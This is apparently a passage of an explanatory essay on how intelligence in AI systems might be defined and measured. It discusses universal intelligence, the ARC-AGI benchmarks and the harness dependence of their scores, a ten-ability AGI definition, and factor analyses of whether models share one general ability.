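Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that IQ tests already reward applying this principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58.

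Suppose there were only two environments, with made-up complexities. In an alternation game with K = 3, the agent earns rewards by doing the opposite of what it did last time. The other environment is chess, with K = 10. A generalist expects a reward of 0.8 in the alternation game and 0.1 in chess. A chess specialist expects 0.2 and 0.9. The weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, so

generalist: 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.100
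specialist: 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.026.

The generalist scores almost four times as high for intelligence, though the specialist has the higher average reward. By the same logic, Legg and Hutter conclude that a very basic learner, which keeps statistics on which action brought the most reward after each observation, has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Proving that a 50-bit description is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, but in practice they test sequences for a long list of particular patterns. Similarly, a tester could try an agent in a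 finite sample of environments.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, did this by generating random programs in a tiny programming language and using them as environments. Random generation produces short programs more often, so the sample roughly reproduces the weights in the formula. The test ranked the agents in a sensible order, with one that acted at random at the bottom, simple learners in the middle, and an approximation of AIXI at the top. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical agent that would get the highest possible Υ, though no computer could run it.

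A harder objection is that the scores depend on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure K. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, but each bit doubles or halves a weight. Suppose that in some other language chess is a built-in command with K = 3, while the alternation game takes 10 bits. The generalist would then score about 0.013 and the specialist about 0.113, reversing their order.

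Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple reference machines. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, without a restriction to simple machines, any agent a computer can run, however stupid, scores as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine. Their proof uses an environment that gives high rewards as long as the agent does exactly what the stupid agent would do, and no reward ever again after any departure. They choose a reference machine on which this environment has an extremely short program, so that it gets almost all the weight. They also showed that the AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another, and concluded that this measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

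It is fair to reply that nobody would choose such a contrived language, and that a ranking which holds up across many natural ones still means something. This reply suits Legg and Veness's approach. But it requires someone to judge which languages are natural, which the mathematics was supposed to make unnecessary, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the simplest machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights, though it supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments. Forecasters also have a practical reason to be wary of the weights, which favour tiny formal games over anything as complicated as a hospital or a software company.

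### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that a developer can buy almost any level of skill, either by building knowledge into a system or by giving it unlimited practice. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

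generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the information it received while learning. If two systems with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard in a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after a million, they are equally skilled, but the faster learner is far more intelligent. The full formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training. Its quantities are based on the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Υ, it cannot be computed.

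Chollet released a test with the paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to let objects fall until they hit something. Chollet tried to hold priors constant by requiring only knowledge that young children have, such as counting and the idea of an object. He tried to limit experience by giving only a few examples and using a new rule in each puzzle.

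The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and has released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the grids but combines more rules. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small video games in which an agent must explore and work out the rules and the goal without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

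| Version | Launch | Early language model score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024), 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025), 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 3% (o3) | 17.6% (GPT-5.1), 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro), 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

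ARC Prize also publishes the cost of each score, since a system that needs huge amounts of computing to reach its answers is not efficient. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.65 per puzzle, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% at $1.47. On ARC-AGI-2, it lists 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle for the Pro model and 52.9% at $1.90 for a cheaper version of GPT-5.2. These costs show how efficiently a finished model answers, but they leave out the data and practice used to train it.

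ARC-AGI-3 seemed to be the version that language models could not do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI was puzzled that its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did badly, even though it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of the problem to the harness, the software around a model in a test. The score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and one that compressed long histories to fit into the model's input. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

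On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $19,000. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, much as in OpenAI's July experiment. On runs that succeeded with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and was about 3.7 times as fast.

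Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's earlier coverage made this mistake. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a roughly eightfold increase.

The same model's score differed by 37 percentage points depending on what it could remember, which makes it hard to read the score as a measure of the model's intelligence alone. The higher score is arguably fairer. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also learn a game slowly, and we would blame their memory before their intelligence. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. But OpenAI designed these features for its own models, so the Standard score is still better for comparing companies. Harnesses affect scores on many other benchmarks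 too, often for more mundane reasons.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than its predecessors to measuring intelligence as Chollet defined it, because it takes account of how many actions an agent needs. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developing a shorthand to keep track of them. In a comment published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this a step change in how efficiently a model learns to handle new environments.

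That is efficiency within the game, but Chollet's denominator also includes everything relevant that a system learned beforehand. Outsiders don't know how much Astra practised on similar games. A developer could train a model on thousands of imitations, and the model would then need few actions in the real test because little about it would be new. ARC Prize keeps the test games private, which makes the answers hard to memorise but doesn't prevent this kind of practice. The scores are strong evidence that AI systems can now learn small unfamiliar games at least as fast as people. But without an estimate of priors and past experience, we can't tell from the scores how intelligent the systems are in Chollet's sense.

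Low scores were also ambiguous. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic. Models did much worse, though people would hardly have noticed the change. Some of the early failures therefore probably occurred because models didn't see the grid properly.

OpenAI presented the 99.9% as part of its argument that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Chollet had long treated ARC as a test that an AGI should pass, which is a weaker claim than saying that any AI that passes it is an AGI.

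### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It breaks this down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, which draws on about a century of research into which human test scores rise and fall together. The model groups many narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, into broad ones, such as working memory. Most versions put g at the top.

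The definition has ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, so that 100% would be AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
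| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | learning lasting new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perceiving, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
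| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Anyone can grade a system, because the paper specifies tasks and gives examples without tying them to a fixed set of questions. Having no fixed questions prevents a model from meeting the definition just by memorising a benchmark, but two graders may reach different totals.

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Most of the rest came from mathematics, reasoning, reading and writing. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. For instance, GPT-5 itself would keep nothing from a conversation it had with a user yesterday, because its developers froze it after training.

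Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten abilities equally. A system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still gets nine points for its speed, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new can count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another. With a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), GPT-5 would get zero overall because it has a zero on one ability, even if it had full marks on the other nine.

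Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They chose equal weights to favour breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall while having a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They add that developers often use one ability to make up for the lack of another. For example, a model that accepts very long inputs can reread everything that happened this week, which looks like long-term memory until the task goes on for months.

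*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten parts in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones that a favourite system fails. But it also notes that the definition requires a system to cover many areas without requiring it to cope with new conditions. The distinction between skill and intelligence therefore still matters. A system can earn the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics combined with skills it acquired in training. Chollet would give more attention to on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage, which depend more on dealing with something new.

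The ten groups also come from correlations between abilities in people. A person who can do calculus can nearly always remember what happened yesterday, but GPT-5 shows that a machine can have one ability without the other. The list is still useful for finding which abilities a machine lacks, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has since proposed its own cognitive taxonomy for a similar purpose. It is less clear that a total across the groups measures a quantity that machines have more or less of.

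The main weakness for forecasters is that there are so few scores: in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only those of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja, one of the co-authors, nevertheless gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott went through the missing points one by one and judged that ordinary research and engineering would supply most of them, but that memory storage would need a breakthrough about as big as the one behind the first reasoning models. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

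Extrapolating in a straight line gives nearly the same date. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate, the remaining 38 points would take about 37 months, until September 2028. I wouldn't rely much on this agreement, because a straight line fits any two scores and there's no obvious way to equate a point for hearing speech with a point for learning continually.

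### Generality instead of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI researchers should try to measure generality instead of intelligence. It compares models' ARC scores with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and finds that a model ahead on one was often not ahead on the other. This is evidence against using ARC scores to predict which model people will prefer. It is weaker evidence against ARC as a measure of intelligence, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout.

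Their main argument is conceptual. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a good system does well on many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents them all (stability), and that an underlying property called intelligence produces the success (realism). They keep only generality, which they define as a model's average performance over tasks drawn from some distribution. They imagine engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and may find that the three sports make incompatible demands. An engineer who aims for good average performance across all three doesn't need to assume stability or realism.

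An average hides a good deal, so Dhar and colleagues also look at how success changes with difficulty. Let ψ(h) be a model's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and let h̄ be the average difficulty of the tasks on which it succeeds. They define the spread S by

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and take 1/S as a measure of generality. Suppose difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10. One model solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but S is about 3.2 for the model with a clean cut-off and 6.5 for the patchy one, so the first counts as twice as general. This matches the intuition that a system which fails at random on easy tasks has gaps in its abilities.

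However, the formula gives a model a worse score for succeeding on a wider range of difficulties, even with no gaps. A model that solved every task from 0 to 10 would have a spread of about 9.1, and so would count as less general than either of the others. The measure would have to account for how far up the scale a model gets before anyone could use it to compare a weak model with a strong one or track progress over time.

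Someone also has to choose Q. Legg and Hutter's Υ is also a weighted sum of performance over environments, with 2^(−K) in place of Q, and the problem with choosing a reference machine was that the choice affects those weights. Dhar and colleagues leave Q open, which at least lets a forecaster pick tasks that resemble the work in question. If Q consists of tasks that accountants do, a high average directly shows that the system can do much of an accountant's job.

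But it gives no reason to expect success at anything outside Q. To predict success in nursing or physics from success in accountancy, a forecaster has to assume that the same abilities produce both, which is close to the realism that Dhar and colleagues reject. Researchers can test whether AI systems' scores behave as if they had such a common source.

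## Do AI systems have one general ability?

Psychologists inferred a general factor in people from the correlations between their scores on different tests. Since 2023, researchers have looked for one in AI systems, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, a forecaster can follow one number instead of dozens. How far to trust that number depends on why the scores are correlated.

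### From a table of scores to a factor

Suppose five models take four benchmarks and get these invented scores, in per cent:

| Model | Maths | Science | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| 5 | 70 | 80 | 40 | 30 |

The benchmarks have different averages and spreads, so the analyst first standardises each one by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. The scores on each of the four benchmarks then become −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41 in some order.

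The analyst finds the correlation between two benchmarks by multiplying each model's two standardised scores and averaging the products. For maths and science the products are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 2, so the correlation is 0.8. Coding and office work also correlate at 0.8, and the other four pairs correlate at 0.6. All the correlations in this table are positive, a pattern called a positive manifold.

Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the four standardised scores that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. In this table the best weights are equal, at ½ each. The variance of that sum, called its eigenvalue, is then the total of any one benchmark's correlations, including its correlation of 1 with itself:

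1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.

Each of the four standardised benchmarks has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4, and the first component, with an eigenvalue of 3, accounts for 75% of it. The second component contrasts maths and science with coding and office work. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, or 15% of the variance. The remaining two components account for 5% each.

On the first component, models 1 and 2 both score −2.12 and models 3, 4 and 5 all score 1.41. This separates the weak models from the strong ones, but it doesn't show that model 5 is the best at maths and science and only average at coding and office work.

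Factor analysis starts from a different assumption, that each benchmark also measures something of its own. With two factors, a standardised score is

z = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + e,

where f₁ and f₂ are the model's levels on the factors, the loadings λ₁ and λ₂ show how strongly the benchmark depends on each factor, and e is the part specific to that benchmark. If the factors are uncorrelated, two benchmarks correlate only through their loadings. Here, squared loadings of 0.7 on the first factor and 0.1 on the second reproduce the table exactly, if coding and office work have negative loadings on the second factor. Benchmarks in the same pair then correlate at 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and benchmarks from different pairs at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

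The first factor therefore accounts for 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 units of variance and the second for 0.4. The first factor's share is 70% of all the variance (2.8/4), but 87.5% of the common variance (2.8/3.2), which is the part that the benchmarks share. The share of one general dimension in the same table is thus 75%, 70% or 87.5%, depending on the definition, so percentages from different studies are only comparable if the studies use the same definition.

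An analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep, since even random scores produce a first component. A common method, parallel analysis, generates many random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are seldom matched in the random tables.

### Three factors, then one

The main early studies were *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). Kearns, Krakauer and Zhu have since analysed other sets of models.

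| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% of all variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 65.6% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of common variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | 90% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79.4% of all variance, 74.5% of common variance |

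These correlations are higher than those in people, whose scores on different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to Ilić and Gignac.

Unlike the other studies, Burnell and colleagues found no dominant factor. They analysed the results of models such as GPT-3 on HELM, a large set of language tasks. A rule that balances fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the basic skill of predicting the next word). The best evidence that these were separate came from instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow instructions. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), which would be surprising if both depended on a single ability.

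The sample was small, though, and 17 of the 29 AI models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three-factor model also fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They had planned to fit a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it, but this gave impossible results, including negative variances. They then fitted a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading, so they chose the structure behind their 65.6% after seeing the data. However, parallel analysis also pointed to a single dimension.

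Part of this factor's strength probably comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve were parts of MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and none tested spatial ability. The tests were also long, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still well above the human figure.

The failure of the four planned abilities raises the question of whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Psychologists expect tests of the same ability to agree with one another (convergent validity) and to agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Ilić and Gignac had classed HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, as a test of reasoning. It met neither expectation, because it correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two other reasoning tests but at 0.95 with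 a reading test and about 0.85 with tests of knowledge in ethics and health.

Even tests with similar content can have weakly correlated scores. The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two sets of questions that both came from MMLU's elementary mathematics section. Spearman's correction for unreliable tests raises this only to about 0.44. A forecaster therefore can't assume that scores on two benchmarks will rise and fall together just because they share a label such as "reasoning" or "mathematics".

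### Is the common factor just model size?

Neural networks with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, tend to do better on most tests. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on their general factor. Kearns suspected that such factors were largely proxies for model size.

He used 19 short tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters. He then kept only the residuals, meaning how far each model scored above or below the curve. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 for the raw scores to 0.48 for the residuals.

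Size therefore explains some of the pattern, but not most of it. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the average correlation between human tests. Size also accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

Kearns nevertheless calls the dominant factor illusory. In his simplest model, one factor carried 72% of the common variance. When he converted the scores to a log-odds scale and added size as a cause of the abilities, the variance split into factors of 41%, 36% and 14%. But when he converted the scores without including size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the change of scale broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no further difference. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion instead raised the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 91.8%.

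Kearns also found that a model's scores on other tasks predict its score on a new task much better than its size does, which counts against the idea that the common factor is merely size. He left out each task in turn and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict the scores of the top 20% on that task. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for principal components of the other tasks and 1.16 for his own factors. The gap between the last two could easily be due to chance.

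### Products improved year by year

The main objection to all these studies is that AI models aren't a random sample from a population, as the people in a psychological study ideally are. They are products that companies improve every year, often using similar data and methods. If newer models are better at everything, any two benchmarks will correlate, even if they measure unrelated abilities.

A shared upward trend can produce a high correlation between otherwise unrelated scores. Suppose that among models released in the same year, maths and law scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the average score in each subject rises by 20 points a year. If a researcher pools models from three successive years, the correlation between maths and law will be about 0.91, entirely because of the trend. High correlations across several years of models are therefore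 weak evidence of a general ability.

Krakauer and Zhu both tested whether AI systems have one general ability by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing the residuals. A model's residual shows whether it scored better or worse than is typical for its release date.

For Krakauer's 19 models, the trend accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing it lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations remained positive. Zhu used a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. It covered 421 configurations, each a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, so the main results use those. In Zhu's data, removing the trend lowered the first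 factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

On this evidence, release date explains part of the common factor, probably less than half, but there are two reasons for caution. If progress was uneven, a straight line may miss some of the trend, making the general factor look too strong. But newer models are better partly because developers have found better methods, so removing the trend also removes real differences in ability.

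Comparing models released at about the same time removes the need to fit a trend. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks: MMLU, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four from after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer calls this the "rise and fall" of the general factor, and suggests that models became more specialised once companies stopped all using the same approach.

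The last figure is weak evidence. Random scores for seven models on four unrelated tests would give a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty, and random scores for four models would do so more often. Newer models had also come close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, which leaves few differences between models and can weaken correlations. The 80% among the seven models from 2024 is much stronger evidence, because chance would produce a share that high less than once in a thousand times. It suggests that models of similar age shared a common factor.

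Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so each model's residuals must add up to nearly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. For five benchmarks with equal variances, this alone would produce an average correlation of −0.25. The negative correlations are therefore not evidence that getting better at one task makes a model worse at another. The positive correlations between competition mathematics and hard science questions (0.59) and between school arithmetic and coding (0.53) are more informative, though 19 models are too few to settle how abilities group together.

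Adjusting for date or size does not account for how models are related to one another. Many of those on Hugging Face are modified versions of a few originals, such as Meta's Llama models. Companies also train on overlapping collections of web pages and know which benchmarks their customers will look at. Hundreds of models may therefore provide only a few dozen independent pieces of evidence about which abilities go together.

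The factor can still be useful for forecasting even though it partly reflects a shared trend, because that trend is what someone predicting next year's models wants to know. If companies keep improving everything at once, one number will continue to summarise their progress well, whatever the cause. But this depends on what companies choose to do. If one of them put most of its effort into coding, its coding scores could rise quickly while its other scores barely moved, and a general index would then predict both badly.

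### Do tests of paid work measure something different?

Many forecasters care more about paid work than about exams, and four of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's study are meant to represent paid work. In GDPval, judges compare models' answers to professional tasks. In Terminal-Bench, a model does jobs by typing commands into a computer. τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a model can deal with customers while using software tools. The other eight benchmarks cover knowledge, science, coding, long documents and following instructions.

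Zhu set four hypotheses in advance. File records date the plan to about an hour before the data download, but Zhu only deposited it publicly afterwards.

| Hypothesis | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | more than 50% of common variance | supported: 74.5% |
| That factor follows release date | date explains at least 30% of it, and more than of any other factor | supported: 50.5% |
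| | removing date lowers its share by at least 15 points | failed: 14.9 points |
| The work benchmarks form their own factor | parallel analysis keeps such a factor | failed: it kept only one factor |
| Several factors predict work scores better than one number | the gain is clearly above zero, overall and on most of the four benchmarks | supported, with linear methods |

Failing the 15-point threshold by 0.1 points means very little. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Zhu had originally planned to count each model once instead of including several settings of the same model, and counted that way, the drop was 24.1 points. The threshold also came from a misreading of Kearns.

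The other failure is more important. It comes from a structural test of whether the four work benchmarks share enough with one another, beyond what they share with all the other benchmarks, to count as a separate factor. In the raw scores, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second was 0.91, well below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept only one factor. It still kept only one after Zhu removed the effect of release date.

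When Zhu made the analysis produce three factors anyway, all four work benchmarks did load mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a test of general knowledge had a loading of 0.69 on this factor, higher than those of two work benchmarks, so even this exploratory result doesn't isolate an ability to do paid work.

Zhu's other test leaves out one benchmark and tries to predict models' scores on it from the other eleven. One version uses a single number, the average of the eleven standardised scores, and the other uses three factors calculated from them. Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups and predicted each group's scores using only the other four, including when calculating the factors. This prevents a method from doing well just because it was fitted to the scores it is predicting.

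The average explained 77.1% of the variation in scores on the work benchmarks, and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, or about a sixth, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four benchmarks, but the result for τ²-Bench was too uncertain to show whether they improved.

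These figures come from ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. Elastic net, a similar linear method, gave almost the same gain. But Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which repeatedly split the models into groups, such as those above and below some level on a factor. With these, the three factors did worse than the average on all four work benchmarks, increasing the squared error by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other.

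The tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with one number, and they can easily fit noise with three inputs and only 96 cases. This is some reason to prefer the linear result. However, the plan didn't specify which method would decide the question, and an advantage that depends on the method is weaker evidence than one that appears with all of them.

The structural and predictive tests can give different results because a pattern can be too small to count as a factor and still improve predictions a little. In the invented table, the second component had an eigenvalue of only 0.6, which is too low to keep under the usual rules. But of the two main components, only the second separates model 5, which is relatively weak at coding, from models 3 and 4.

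The extra factors helped even more with the eight other benchmarks, where the average gain was 0.048. They therefore show that one number doesn't fully describe models' abilities in general, but they are not evidence of a special ability for paid work. Some of the gain may also come from similarities between benchmarks. For instance, when Zhu left out Terminal-Bench, a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks remained among the eleven. Zhu did not run the stricter test of leaving out all the work benchmarks at once.

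### Is there an IQ for AI?

AI models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. In Zhu's data, an average of eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on work benchmarks that weren't part of the average. Release date and model size explained only 46%, so the average adds a good deal of information beyond those two factors. Gabriel Alfour, a critic of the race to build more powerful AI, titled an essay *There Is No IQ for AI*. This evidence would count against the title if it meant that models' scores don't rise and fall together.

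The slogan is much more plausible if it means that no number yet predicts how AI systems perform outside tests, as IQ does for outcomes such as people's job performance. These five studies only predict benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. A common factor among tests may help predict how well a model will do a job, but that has to be tested separately.

Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Adding such a test to a set of benchmarks wouldn't change the general factor among these two models, however important memory is for a job that lasts for months.

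Even among tests that models can do, the common factors predict scores on some much better than on others. When Kearns predicted the best models' scores on tasks he had left out, the squared error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and 5.88 for working out when someone was free during the day. A single number is most useful for predicting scores on a new benchmark that resembles the old ones. Forecasters who use indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number, rely on that resemblance.

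### Profiles of many abilities

An alternative is to measure what each question requires and compare that with what each model can do. Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues developed one such method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), and published it in 2025 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. José Hernández-Orallo, a member of the team, had earlier argued for basing difficulty on the task itself instead of on how many people fail it.

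ADeLe has 18 scales. Some describe abilities such as logical reasoning, some describe knowledge of particular fields, and others cover features that make a question harder, such as its length. Each scale has a written guide defining its levels, starting at 0, and a language model uses these guides to rate every question. For example, a question about a rare disease might need level 4 medical knowledge but only level 1 mathematics.

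The researchers then look at how a model's success rate falls as the demand on a scale rises. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. The result is a profile of 18 abilities, which can help explain a failure. If a model has an ability of 5 in medical knowledge and 2 in mathematics, it will probably diagnose the disease and fail the puzzle. Its average score would not show which one it is likely to get right.

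A profile of this kind depends much less on which models are in the sample than a general factor does. Adding a hundred new models can change every correlation between benchmarks, and therefore the factor, but a question rated as needing level 4 mathematics keeps that rating. Researchers can also add harder questions at higher levels without starting a new scale, so the scales need not saturate when a benchmark does.

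Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. For each model, they trained a separate program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They compared these predictions with those of programs that used only the question's text, including a language model trained for the purpose. The ratings gave better predictions, and their advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the programs' training data. Forecasters most need a theory of ability for such unfamiliar questions.

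These results still concern short test questions, and they don't show that the 18 scales are the right ones. The researchers chose the scales, and a language model's ratings may contain mistakes that happen to help on existing benchmarks. The levels are defined by written descriptions, so the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

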